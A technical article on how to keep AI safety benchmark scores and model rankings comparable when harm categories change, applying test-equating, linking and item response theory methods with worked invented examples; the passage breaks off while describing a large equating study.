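# Keeping AI safety benchmark scores comparable when harm categories change

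## Why a safety score stops being comparable when its harm categories change

An AI safety benchmark is a standard test of how often a language model produces harmful output. Its developers write prompts that invite such output and sort them into harm categories, such as hate or self-harm. They run many models on the same prompts and publish the percentage of each model's responses that break the benchmark's rules, so a lower score indicates a safer model.

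Benchmark makers often change their harm categories. They add one when a new risk draws attention, drop one whose definition proved unclear, or split a broad one into narrower ones. Each dated list of categories and their definitions is a taxonomy version, and percentages from different versions are not necessarily comparable. Switching versions can double a model's score, or let another model overtake it, even if its responses stay the same.

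### From prompts to a ranking

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the full procedure for version 1.0 of AILuminate, a benchmark that the nonprofit MLCommons maintains. It covers 12 harm categories, from violent crimes to specialised advice on elections, money, health and law. The official test has 1,000 prompts per category, which MLCommons keeps confidential so that developers cannot tune their models to them. The model under test answers each prompt in a single turn. An automated judge, made up of several language models and a rule for combining their verdicts, then marks each response as violating or not violating a written standard, which sets out what a response may contain in each category. People check a small share of the verdicts. An item is a prompt together with the rule for marking responses to it.

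The violation rate is the percentage of responses that are violating. It is calculated for each category and across all items, and the rate across all items is the overall score. Because every AILuminate category has 1,000 items, the overall score equals the plain average of the 12 category rates.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% use the share of passes and failures as their main or only measure. The weight each harm category gets in that share varies between benchmarks. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has ten prompts for each of its 44 narrow categories. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 100 prompts on copyright and 22 on general harm, so a percentage over all its prompts gives copyright more than four times as much weight as general harm. *HELM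 Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines HarmBench with four other benchmarks, and its overall score is the average over the five.

Weighting harm categories equally is also a choice. Yu and colleagues compared benchmark categories with WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found that sexual content made up about 5.9% of WildChat queries and self-harm about 0.05%. Equal weights ignore this difference in how often users ask about each category.

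Take an invented benchmark with four equally weighted categories and three invented models, A, B and C. Their violation rates in version 1, in percent, are:

| Model | Violent crime | Hate | Self-harm | Sexual content | Overall, version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 5.0 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

From safest to least safe, the ranking is A, B, C.

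### Five kinds of change

Replacing the prompts in a category can make it much harder, even if its name and definition stay the same. Benchmark makers have good reason to replace prompts, and MLCommons holds a reserve set that it can rotate into the official AILuminate test if models start to overfit. But difficulty depends heavily on wording. Xie and colleagues rewrote their 440 prompts in 20 styles and compared how often models complied. Adding technical terms raised the compliance rate by 8 to 19 percentage points in all eight models they tested, and an appeal to authority raised it by 61 points for GPT-4o. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the exact figures will have changed since.

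Adding a harm category shifts different models' overall scores by different amounts. If an equally weighted average over *k* categories gains one more, each model's overall score changes by (new rate − old overall score) / (*k* + 1), which moves it towards that model's rate in the new category. Xie and colleagues built their list by having GPT-4 assign prompts from ten older datasets to categories. Four of them read the prompts that fitted nowhere and decided whether to add a category or subdivide an existing one, repeating this until they all agreed. Tests for AI agents, which act through software tools, have grown in a similar way. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) extends an older taxonomy with additions that include a harm category for compliance, legal and auditability problems.

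*SORRY-Bench* (2024) began with 45 categories and 450 prompts. In March 2025 its makers removed the category "Impersonation" because, according to the dataset notes for SORRY-Bench (2025), its definition was ambiguous and most models more or less fulfilled such requests. The second reason implies that the removal lowered most models' fulfillment rates. A model that had fulfilled 30% of all requests, including every impersonation request, would drop to 28.4% on the remaining 44 categories, although none of its responses had changed. A model that had fulfilled 30% overall but refused every impersonation request would rise to 30.7%. The effect is small with 45 categories but can be large in a benchmark with only four or five.

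Dropping prompts can also remove violations that belong to other categories. AILuminate records a violation under the prompt's category, whatever harm the response contains. Ghosh and colleagues describe a defamation prompt whose response defames nobody but helps with a nonviolent crime. Removing the defamation prompts would remove that evidence about nonviolent crime.

**A split category.** Several older datasets had one broad category, "Illegal Activities", which Xie and colleagues replaced with narrower ones such as fraud and animal-related crimes. When categories have equal weight, splitting one gives its subject more influence on the average. Suppose the invented benchmark had split sexual content into two halves, with each model's rate the same in both. Averaged over the resulting five categories, A would stay at 3.0 and C at 6.0, but B would go from 5.0 to 5.6 because its weakest subject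 now counted twice. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a proposal for standard records of AI risk, handles splits by storing the name of the parent category with each new one, so that analysts can pool the records under the old heading. Pooling makes the subject count once again, but it does not help where the new halves also received new prompts.

**A redefined category** keeps its name but is marked by a different rule, which makes this the easiest kind of change to overlook. For example, AILuminate's standard allows a response to give legal advice if it includes a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional. Xie and colleagues count any substantial help with the request as fulfilling it, with or without a disclaimer. An answer that gives substantial legal help and includes a disclaimer would therefore pass under the first rule and fail under the second. A benchmark that switched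 from the first rule to the second would report a higher failure rate on legal advice for every model that had relied on disclaimers.

A new taxonomy often comes with a new judge. MLCommons tuned models in its judge on responses that human raters had labelled under the written standard, so a new category or definition calls for new labels and probably new tuning. The wording of a judge's instructions alone can change scores substantially. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected one set of responses from six models to the 400 HarmBench prompts and had a single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4-6, mark them under 12 differently worded instructions that all contained the same definition of harm. The rate for one model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a spread of 24.2 points. Copyright prompts were by far the most sensitive category,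 with a spread of 39.6 points, while the rate for harassment prompts did not change. Zhang had no human labels to check against, so the experiment shows how much the instructions disagree but not which is right. If a benchmark changes its categories and its judge at the same time, nobody can tell from the published scores how much of a difference is due to either.

### How A falls from first to last

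Version 2 of the invented benchmark drops the sexual content category and adds one for specialised advice. The models stay the same, as do the prompts and the judge for the other three categories.

| Model | Average of the three shared categories | Sexual content (version 1 only) | Specialised advice (version 2 only) | Overall, version 1 | Overall, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3 | 20 | 3.0 | 7.25 |
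| B | 4.0 | 8 | 6 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| C | 6.0 | 6 | 10 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

The ranking is now B, C, A. Each model's overall score changed by a quarter of the difference between its rates in the new category and the old one. A's score rose 4.25 points, B's fell 0.5 and C's rose 1.0. On violent crime, hate and self-harm alone, the order is still A, B, C.

How far A falls depends on the weights. If the three shared categories divide the remaining weight equally, A keeps first place only while specialised advice carries less than one-fifteenth of the total (about 7%), and stays ahead of C only while it carries less than three-thirteenths (about 23%). Weighting all four categories equally gives specialised advice 25%, which puts A behind C.

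A gap like A's is realistic. Most of the 56 models that Xie and colleagues tested readily gave legal advice, while Gemini-1.5-Flash refused every request for it. Xie and colleagues attribute such differences partly to developers' policies. For example, GPT-4o mostly answered requests for advice on adult topics that earlier OpenAI models had refused, in line with a policy document OpenAI published in May 2024.

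Changing a benchmark's harm categories can reverse the ranking of two models, because refusals do not appear to come from a single underlying tendency to refuse harmful requests. If they did, a change of categories would mostly shift all models up or down together, and reversals would be rare. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one tendency could explain the responses of 81 models to 398 HarmBench prompts. Statistical models with several underlying dimensions predicted held-out responses clearly better than those with one. The result holds for that pool of models, and the extra dimensions may reflect the form of a request as much as its subject, since three groups of prompts (direct requests, requests inside a longer context, and copyright) predicted almost as well as HarmBench's seven harm categories. Either way, two models with equal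 totals can differ sharply on a particular behaviour, and a new mix of prompts can reveal the difference.

### Measuring how far two rankings agree

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, on a scale from 1 for identical order to −1 for exactly reversed order. Two versions are common.

Kendall's tau counts pairs of models. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same model ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With *n* models and no ties,

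tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2).

Between version 1 (A, B, C) and version 2 (B, C, A), the pair B–C is concordant, while A–B and A–C are discordant. Tau is (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33.

Spearman's rho works on the places that models occupy. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, then

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

A moves from rank 1 to rank 3, B from 2 to 1, and C from 3 to 2. The squared differences are 4, 1 and 1, which sum to 6, so rho is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. Because the differences are squared, one model that moves many places affects rho more than several models that each move one place.

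Both coefficients ignore the size of the gaps between scores. In version 2 only a quarter of a point separates C from A, yet their change of order counts as much as the change between A and B, which are now 2.75 points apart. Average tau can also be high when the order of two models is unstable. In Zhang's experiment the rankings under the 12 judge instructions had a mean tau of 0.89, which for six models (15 pairs) means fewer than one discordant pair on average. In a further analysis that also varied the judge model, mean tau was 0.74, or roughly two discordant pairs. Yet when Zhang randomly redrew the test prompts 1,000 times, the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 differed between at least two of the 12 instructions in 83.6% of the redraws, so the 0.89 is little help in choosing between those two models.

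### Two questions behind one number

MLCommons offers AILuminate to guide developers and inform purchasers. Developers mostly want to know whether a model has changed since the last test, while purchasers want to know which model is safer. The overall score is meant to serve both groups, but changing the harm categories makes it less useful to each in a different way.

Scores from two dates show whether a model changed only if the benchmark stayed the same. A's score rose from 3.0 to 7.25 because the harm categories changed, not because A became much less safe.

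Models A, B and C all took the same test within each version, so one can compare their safety using a single version. Version 2 puts B first, which is correct for an equally weighted average of its four categories. But the ranking depends on which categories are included, and people with sound reasons choose different ones. AILuminate treats sexual content and specialised advice as contextual hazards, which users of the standard may leave out where they do not matter, so a children's service and a legal help desk could reasonably score the same models on different categories. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic-language safety benchmark, reports that the field still lacks full consensus on how to define safety categories. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grouped the prompts of five open benchmarks by meaning and found that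 one concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Very Good" or "Good" on AILuminate, but those grades are specific to that benchmark's 12 categories and its judge.

Comparing models only on the shared categories restores the order A, B, C, but it throws away specialised advice, presumably the reason for the revision. Benchmark makers have four other responses:

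- They can link the versions, that is, relate scores on one to scores on the other, through anchor items that stay unchanged in both; the strictest form of linking is equating, after which users can treat the two sets of scores as interchangeable.
- They can run one or more fixed reference models on every version and score all other models relative to them.
- They can report each version separately and connect the two with a bridge study, which measures the same models or responses under both.
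- They can recompute the ranking on many different subsets of the categories, a procedure called category resampling, and publish how stable each model's place is.

Linking, reference models and bridge studies mainly help determine whether a model changed, while category resampling helps determine which model is safer and can be done within a single version of the benchmark.

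## What equating requires, and how anchor items put two versions on one scale

Testing programmes had to link versions of a test long before AI benchmarks existed. In the First World War, the US Army gave recruits an intelligence test, Army Alpha, in several versions to prevent cheating. According to the handbook chapter *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), the test's developers assigned questions to the versions at random, checked how hard each version was, and treated scores on the versions that passed this check as interchangeable. In 1941, the SAT, an American university admissions test, first used shared questions to link its editions.

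Most equating theory concerns exam questions that people answer correctly or incorrectly. It carries over to a safety benchmark if responses that follow the rules count as correct and responses that violate them count as incorrect. Equating applies only to editions of a test that follow the same blueprint, which testing specialists call *forms*. Two versions of a safety benchmark with different harm categories are often closer to two different tests.

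### The conditions for equating

Equating corrects only for unintended differences in difficulty between forms. Moses gives six conditions for it, as Paul Holland and Neil Dorans formulated them in 2006 after decades of work by Frederic Lord, Michael Kolen, Robert Brennan and others.

Both forms must measure the same construct, the testing term for the quality a score should reflect. New hate prompts could meet this condition if they keep the old definition of hate and the old mix of topics and styles. Version 2 of the invented benchmark cannot, because it replaces sexual content with specialised advice, so its overall score reflects a different set of behaviours.

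Testing conditions must also match. For pupils, these include instructions, timing and whether the test is on paper or computer. For language models, they include the judge, any standing instructions the model receives before the prompt, and the settings that control how random its output is. Small differences can add up. *Technical Aspects of Links* (National Research Council, 1999) describes an example from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a survey of American pupils. NAEP's managers changed several details of its reading test in 1984, and the 1986 results showed large losses among 9- and 17-year-olds. Investigators found a number of very small effects that together made a substantial difference, though none could have caused the fall alone.

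Reliability, the consistency of scores across equivalent sets of items, must be equal in the two forms and high in both. If it differs, according to testing lore repeated by the National Research Council, anyone who expects to do badly should pick the less reliable form, which offers a better chance of a lucky score. Similarly, a developer who expects a model to do badly can gain by choosing a short benchmark over a long one. A model that violates the rules 5% of the time has about a 12% chance of showing a violation rate of 2% or lower on 100 prompts, and practically no chance of doing so on 1,000.

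Equity means that a test taker at any given level should have no reason to prefer one form over the other. For equally safe models, converted scores from the new form should have the same distribution as scores on the old one. Lord, who introduced this condition, concluded that it holds exactly only if both forms are free of measurement error or are so alike that equating is unnecessary.

The conversion must be symmetric, so that converting a score to the other form and back returns the original score. Ordinary regression, which predicts one score from another, is not symmetric because, as Holland explains, the line that best predicts Y from X is not the inverse of the line that best predicts X from Y. Suppose two versions have the same average and spread and correlate at 0.8. Regression predicts that a model 10 points above average on one version will be 8 points above average on the other.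 Predicting back from that score gives 6.4 points above average instead of the original 10.

Finally, the conversion must be population invariant, meaning it should be the same whichever group of test takers supplies the data. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, treat this as part of the definition of equating. When two tests cannot be equated, the conversion may change from group to group, so testing for invariance is a useful check on whether they can be.

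Critics have called these conditions vague, impractical or impossible to meet. Moses accepts that real tests rarely meet them fully and treats them as goals. Benchmark makers can still use them to distinguish new prompts in an old category, which can come close to meeting all six conditions, from a new category, which breaks the first.

### Converting scores when the same models take both versions

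The simplest way to collect data for a conversion is the single-group design, in which the same test takers take both versions. Pupils get tired, and the first test may teach them how to answer the second. A language model that answers each prompt in a fresh conversation has neither problem, so benchmark makers can usually run the same models on both versions and compare the results directly. They can't do this with a model its developer has withdrawn, because its old responses may still be on file but nobody can collect its responses to new prompts.

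Let *x* be a model's score on the new version. The aim is to find the equivalent score *y* on the old version. Mean equating assumes that the two versions differ in difficulty by the same number of points everywhere on the scale:

*y* = *x* − (new mean) + (old mean).

Linear equating also allows for a different spread. It matches scores that are the same number of standard deviations from their respective means:

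*y* = (old mean) + (old standard deviation / new standard deviation) × (*x* − new mean).

Equipercentile equating matches whole distributions. If *F*(*x*) is the share of models that score *x* or lower on the new version, and *G* is the corresponding function for the old version, then

*y* = *G*⁻¹(*F*(*x*)),

which means that a score at the 30th percentile of the new version converts to the score at the 30th percentile of the old one. Linear equating gives nearly the same answer when the two distributions have the same shape. Equipercentile equating needs much more data, and testing programmes often smooth the distributions first to reduce the effect of chance.

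Suppose the makers of the invented benchmark had kept all four categories and replaced only the hate prompts, with harder ones written to the same definition. Models A, B and C had violation rates of 4%, 5% and 7% on the old hate prompts, and have 8%, 10% and 14% on the new ones. The mean has risen from 5.33 to 10.67, and the standard deviation has doubled from 1.25 to 2.49. A newly released model that was never tested on the old prompts scores 12% on the new ones. Mean equating converts this to 12 − 10.67 + 5.33 = 6.67%. Linear equating converts it to 5.33 + 0.5 × (12 − 10.67) = 6.0%. Equipercentile equating, with interpolation between the three models, also gives 6.0%, because 12 is halfway between B's and C's new scores and 6 is halfway between their old ones. Mean equating is off because the new prompts doubled every model's rate instead of adding a constant to it.

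The same formulas run without complaint on the overall scores of versions 1 and 2, where equating is not justified:

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 2 converted by linear equating | Version 2 converted by equipercentile equating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 7.25 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| C | 6.0 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 |

The linearly converted scores have the same mean and standard deviation as the version 1 scores, and the equipercentile scores are the version 1 scores reshuffled, with B receiving A's old score, C receiving B's and A receiving C's. Someone who saw only the averages would think the conversion had worked. But the correlation between versions 1 and 2 is about −0.27. Models that did well on one tended to do slightly worse on the other, so no conversion from version 2 can recover a model's version 1 score.

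### Weaker links, and which category changes allow them

When equating isn't possible, a weaker link can still be useful if users know which conclusions it supports. *Linking Educational Assessments* (Mislevy, 1992) cautioned against the belief that statistical methods can make all tests comparable. Mislevy's categories and Robert Linn's became the usual way to describe the alternatives to equating. The National Research Council lists three kinds of link that are weaker than equating.

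Calibration links tests that share a framework but have different specifications, such as a short screening test and the full test. Projection predicts scores on one test from scores on another, and the two need not measure the same thing. It requires test takers who took both, and it works in only one direction. Moderation, the weakest form of linking, connects different tests taken by different groups, either by matching their score distributions or by having experts judge which results are equivalent. For example, a panel might decide that a "Good" grade on one safety benchmark is equivalent to a "Medium risk" grade on another.

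Another common link is the concordance, a table that matches scores on two different tests with similar uses, such as the SAT and its rival the ACT. It uses the same formulas as equating but promises less. Dorans proposed a threshold for publishing one, based on how much knowing a score on test X reduces the uncertainty about a score on test Y. For a correlation *r*, the reduction is

1 − √(1 − *r*²),

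which reaches 50% at *r* = 0.866. Below that, he recommended prediction instead. Real programmes have linked tests that fall short of it. When Virginia changed its school achievement test in 1997, the two eighth-grade mathematics tests correlated at 0.81 among 596 students, which reduces the uncertainty by about 41%. According to the National Research Council, predictions from the old tests matched the new results well for the state as a whole but varied substantially by district. A benchmark maker with a similar link could say roughly how the average model's score had changed, but should be wary of converting the score of any one model.

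The SAT and ACT also show how a different mix of subjects affects score matching. Mathematics makes up 25% of the summed ACT score and 50% of the combined verbal and mathematics score on the SAT. Moses reports that the table matching the two scores differs between men and women and between ethnic groups, and that the difference in weights explains much of this. Adding a category to a safety benchmark also changes the weights in its overall score. If the new category were legal advice, a table matching old and new scores would differ between models that readily give such advice and models that refuse to.

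The table sets out the strongest reasonable response to each kind of category change.

| Change | What the benchmark's makers can do |
|---|---|
| New prompts in an unchanged category, with the same marking rule and judge | Equate scores within that category |
| Far more or far fewer prompts in an unchanged category | Calibrate, and report the larger error of the shorter version |
| Dropped category | Recompute old overall scores without it; no linking needed |
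| Split category, same prompts | Pool the parts again, or recompute old scores with the new weights; no linking needed |
| Split category, new prompts | Equate the pooled parts only if together they follow the old specification; otherwise project |
| Added category | Equate the shared categories separately; for the overall score, at most project |
| Redefined category or new judge | Mark the same responses under both rules (a bridge study); otherwise project |

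Dropped categories are the easiest to handle, because anyone can recalculate the old models' scores exactly on the remaining categories if the category rates are still on file. Added categories are the hardest, because the old version contains no information about them. If nobody ran an older model on specialised advice, a conversion formula can only provide a guess at its score there, based on how other models behaved.

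Equating every category separately does not guarantee that the overall score is comparable. Moses makes this point about composite scores, which combine several tests. If each part keeps its mean, so does the composite, but the composite's spread also depends on how strongly the parts correlate. Suppose older models were weak or strong in all categories at once, while newer models tend to be weak in one and strong in another. Overall scores would then bunch closer to the mean, even though every category's scale had stayed the same. Test makers therefore have to check the composite directly.

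An accurate link between tests can go out of date. In the 1970s the US government paid a million dollars for the Anchor Test Study, which linked eight commercial reading tests using data from 200,000 students. The results were accurate enough to be useful, but the tests had changed by the time the study came out. Safety benchmarks and the models they test change faster than school reading tests did.

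### When different models take each version

If no group of test takers can take both versions, a testing programme can split a large group at random and give each half a different version. In this random-groups design, any difference between the halves' average scores, beyond chance, is a difference in difficulty. The design needs more test takers than a single-group design for the same precision, so it suits AI benchmarks poorly, because they have many prompts but few models to test. A benchmark can more easily follow Army Alpha's developers by writing one large pool of prompts and assigning them to versions at random. The versions will then differ in difficulty only by chance, as long as all the prompts come from the same pool.

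Equating is harder when the models that took the old version are no longer available and a different, probably safer, set of models takes the new one. The nonequivalent groups with anchor test (NEAT) design handles this by giving both groups the same anchor items. Their performance on these items shows how much the groups differ, and any remaining difference in their scores can count as a difference between the versions.

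One method, chained linear equating, applies the linear formula twice. Suppose older models averaged 9% (standard deviation 3) on the old hate prompts and 6% (standard deviation 2) on a set of anchor prompts. Newer models were tested only on the new hate prompts, averaging 10% (standard deviation 4), and the same anchors, averaging 3% (standard deviation 1). A newer model scores 12% on the new prompts.

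1. Among the newer models, 12% is half a standard deviation above average, which corresponds to 3.5% on the anchors.
2. Among the older models, 3.5% on the anchors is 1.25 standard deviations below average, which corresponds to 9 − 1.25 × 3 = 5.25% on the old prompts.

Without the anchors, an analyst might treat the two pools as equally safe. A score half a standard deviation above average would then convert to 10.5%, twice the figure obtained with the anchors. Scores on the anchors show that the newer models are safer, which corrects the error.

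The chained method assumes that each of its two steps would give the same result in the other group. This can't be checked, because the older models were never tested on the new prompts. Another method estimates how each group would have scored on the version it wasn't tested on, assuming that models with the same anchor score would score alike. The two methods agree if the groups perform identically on the anchors, or if anchor scores correlate perfectly with test scores.

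The quality of the link therefore depends heavily on the anchors. Moses repeats the standard advice that anchors should represent the whole test, have a similar average difficulty, and make up at least 20 items or 20% of the test. They should appear in similar positions in both versions, and test makers should screen them for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when two groups with the same overall level perform differently on an item. At 20%, AILuminate, with 1,000 prompts per category, would need about 200 anchors in each, and SORRY-Bench, with ten prompts per category, would need two. Whether safety prompts stay stable enough to serve as anchors is a separate question.

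Some programmes have no anchor items and use background information about the test takers instead. *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating* (Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková, 2026) studies the case where this information includes a score from another test that also came in different forms. It equates the background score first, then the main test. In AI safety, the obvious substitute for anchor items would be models' scores on a second benchmark. The same problem arises if that benchmark has also changed between the older and newer models, because the same score no longer means the same thing in both groups.

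When a benchmark has several versions, often some models have taken versions 1 and 2, others 2 and 3, and a handful 1 and 3. Comparing versions 1 and 3 directly can then give a different answer from comparing them through version 2. Benton's *Simultaneous linear equating for scenarios with optional test versions* shows how to use all these comparisons at once to find a single consistent set of adjustments. If version 1 is two points harder than version 2, and version 2 is one point harder than version 3, then version 1 comes out three points harder than version 3. In his simulated example with four tests, only ten students took both A and D, and they scored 1.80 points lower on D. When the method also used the links through the other two tests, it estimated that D was 2.26 points harder than A.

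### Item response theory and its arbitrary scale

The methods so far work with total scores. Item response theory (IRT) works with single items, which makes it possible to score a model on any selection of items whose properties are already known. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model gives a safe response to an item is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

θ (theta) is the model's safety level, with higher values for safer models. The item's difficulty *b* is the level at which a model has a 50% chance of responding safely. Its discrimination *a* sets how steeply that chance rises around *b*. For an item with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0, a model at level 1.0 responds safely with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%.

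The formula makes two strong assumptions. A single number must describe each AI model's level, and once that number is known, the model's response to one item must not help predict its response to another. Stewart and colleagues found that several dimensions predict refusals on HarmBench better than one, which casts doubt on the first assumption for safety prompts. The formula also requires a lot of data. Benton cites a common recommendation of at least 500 test takers per version for any IRT model more complex than the simplest, in which all items have the same discrimination. Xie and colleagues tested 56 AI models on SORRY-Bench, which was a large study for the field.

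Safety scores raise two further complications. The two-parameter model weights items by their discrimination, so a few sharply discriminating prompts can count for much more than their share of the benchmark, and the equal weights its makers gave to harm categories no longer hold. The usual estimate of θ, the level that makes the observed responses most probable, also does not exist for an AI model that responds safely to every item, because a higher level always fits better. Other methods avoid this by pulling the estimate for such a model towards the average of an assumed distribution.

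The scale of θ has no natural zero or unit. For any slope *A* and intercept *B*, replacing θ with *A*θ + *B*, *b* with *Ab* + *B*, and *a* with *a*/*A* leaves *a*(θ − *b*) unchanged, and therefore every probability too. Analysts usually fix the scale by setting the average level of the models in the data to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. If they analyse two versions separately, the zero and unit of each scale depend on which models took part. A level of 1.0 among this year's models may represent much safer behaviour than a level of 1.0 among last year's. Cook and Eignor (1991), in *IRT Equating Methods*, therefore treat placing separate estimates on one scale as its own step.

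Anchor items make this step possible. Because they are the same items in both versions, their difficulties should differ only by the slope and the intercept. Mean-sigma linking calculates both from the anchors' averages and standard deviations:

*A* = (standard deviation of old difficulties) / (standard deviation of new difficulties)

*B* = (mean of old difficulties) − *A* × (mean of new difficulties)

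old-scale level = *A* × (new-scale level) + *B*.

Suppose three anchors have difficulties of −0.8, 0.2 and 1.2 on the old scale, and −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on the new one. The old difficulties are spread twice as widely, so *A* is 2. The old mean is 0.2 and the new mean is 0, so *B* is 0.2. A model at 1.0 on the new scale is therefore at 2 × 1.0 + 0.2 = 2.2 on the old scale. This conversion doesn't change the model's chance of a safe response. For example, the middle anchor has difficulty 0 on the new scale and 0.2 on the old one. If its discrimination is 2 on the new scale, it is 1 on the old scale, and the model has an 88% chance of a safe response on either scale.

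If each analysis set its pool's average to 0 and standard deviation to 1, the slope and intercept also show how the pool of models has changed. The newer models are on average 0.2 units safer on the old scale, and their safety levels are spread twice as widely.

### What one drifted anchor does

Now suppose the third anchor has become easier, perhaps because developers trained their newer models on that prompt or similar ones. Its difficulty on the new scale falls from 0.5 to −0.1, while the other two anchors stay the same.

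| Anchor | Old scale | New scale, no drift | New scale, third anchor drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Mean | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Standard deviation | 0.816 | 0.408 | 0.216 |

The slope is now 0.816 / 0.216, or about 3.78, and the intercept is 0.2 + 3.78 × 0.2, or about 0.96. The model at 1.0 on the new scale converts to about 4.7 on the old scale, up from 2.2, although its responses are the same.

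Converting both levels to violation rates shows how large a difference of 2.5 is. If the three anchors have a discrimination of 1 on the old scale, a model at level 2.2 would violate the rules on 4.7%, 11.9% and 26.9% of attempts at them, an average of 14.5%. At level 4.7 the average would be 1.4%, so one drifted item makes the model's violation rate look about ten times lower than it is.

Most of the error comes from the slope. If the slope had stayed at 2, the shift in the anchors' mean would have moved the model only from 2.2 to 2.6. The wrong slope stretches the scale around a new-scale level of about −0.42, where the correct and distorted conversions agree. Models above that level look safer than they are and models below it look less safe, by an amount that grows with their distance from it. Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010), in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating*, warn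 that an error in the conversion can affect every test taker's score. Here the error keeps the newer models in the same order but changes how they compare with the older ones, which is the comparison the link was meant to support.

Dropping the drifted anchor would correct the scale, but three anchors are too few to show which one drifted. Without the third anchor, the other two again give a slope of 2 and an intercept of 0.2, and the model returns to 2.2. The data fit equally well if the second anchor drifted instead, which would give a slope of 5 and an intercept of 1.7 and put the model at 6.7. With 20 or more anchors, a single drifted item stands out from the rest and has much less influence if it goes unnoticed.

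Analysts can avoid calculating a slope and intercept by estimating everything on one scale from the start. In concurrent calibration, they pool the data from both versions in one analysis and estimate a single difficulty and discrimination for each anchor. Data are missing wherever a model did not take an item. Each new version requires a new analysis of all the data, which can shift the published levels of older models. Fixed-parameter calibration keeps those levels unchanged. Analysts hold the anchors at their old difficulties and discriminations while they estimate the new items and the newer models' levels, which the glossary *Linking and Equating Terminology* calls anchoring or fixing. Both methods assume that the anchors are stable, and users have to test this separately. Analyzing each version on its own produces two estimates of each anchor's difficulty, which analysts can compare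 to find items that have drifted.

Linking errors also build up when version 3 is linked to version 2, which is linked to version 1. Between 1994 and 2016, the SAT linked each new form to four old ones so that a bad link would stand out from the other three.

### Checking a conversion across groups of models

Population invariance is the condition that benchmark makers can test most directly with their own data. They compute the conversion for the whole pool of models and then for separate groups, such as models from different developers, or downloadable models and those available only as a service. If the versions are forms of one test, the conversions should be about the same.

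Dorans and Holland introduced two measures of how far they differ. The root mean square difference (RMSD) applies to a particular score *x* on the new version:

RMSD(*x*) = √[sum over groups of *w* × (*group's conversion of x* − *pool's conversion of x*)²] / (standard deviation of old-version scores),

where *w* is each group's share of the pool. A second measure, REMSD, averages the squared differences over all scores before taking the root, which gives one figure for the whole conversion.

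Suppose a new-version score of 10% converts to 5.0% when the conversion is computed from the whole pool of models. Computed from two-thirds of the models, the conversion gives 4.7%, and computed from the other third, it gives 5.6%. The weighted mean of the squared differences is 2/3 × 0.09 + 1/3 × 0.36 = 0.18, and its square root is 0.42 percentage points. If old-version scores have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the RMSD is 0.42 / 4, or about 0.11.

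Testing programmes often compare the RMSD with half a unit of the reported score, because a smaller difference usually disappears in rounding. If the benchmark reports whole percentages, the limit is 0.5 points, and the RMSD of 0.42 passes. But the smaller group's conversion is 0.6 points from the pool's and 0.9 points from the larger group's, both above the limit. Kolen and Brennan objected that the RMSD can hide a large gap between two groups, and they suggested comparing the groups directly.

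A link between two tests can also be accurate on average but inaccurate for particular groups. In the 1990s, researchers linked North Carolina's mathematics tests to NAEP with data from 2,824 students. The National Research Council reports that the link predicted statewide results with only modest error, but needed separate adjustments of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups, which made it unsuitable for predicting an individual student's score. Comparing conversions across groups is a weaker check for AI models, because a pool of 50 or 80 models leaves perhaps a dozen in each group, and conversions based on so few can differ by chance alone.

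Some failures are too large to blame on chance. Suppose a pool consists of equal numbers of models that score exactly as A, B and C do on versions 1 and 2 of the invented benchmark. Mean equating for the whole pool subtracts 1.58 points from each version 2 score. Recovering the version 1 scores would instead require subtracting 4.25 points for models like A and 1.0 for models like C, and adding 0.5 for models like B. The RMSD is 1.98 points, or about 1.6 standard deviations of the version 1 scores, and it is the same at every score because mean equating shifts all scores equally.

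## Tests of anchor methods on exams and on language models

A conversion formula returns a number whether or not it is accurate, so researchers can only check it on cases where the right answer is known. They have built such cases from real exams, simulated test takers and the results of hundreds of language models. None of these experiments used safety prompts, so how far they apply to safety benchmarks depends on how similar the conditions are.

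### A thousand exams, each cut in two

The largest test of equating methods comes from Cambridge University Press & Assessment, which runs school exams in England and abroad. Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, compared 69 techniques on 1,000 exams that pupils sat between 2009 and 2023. They picked the exams at random from more than 2,500, all with at least 5,000 candidates and 15 items. About two-thirds were in mathematics or science. Every exam went through the same steps:

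1. They found the item that closest to half the candidates had answered correctly, split the candidates by whether they had gained that mark, and discarded the item.
2. They drew anchor items at random from the rest.
3. They divided the remaining items at random into two halves and added the anchors to both. This produced two forms, X and Y, with about 17 to 20 items each.
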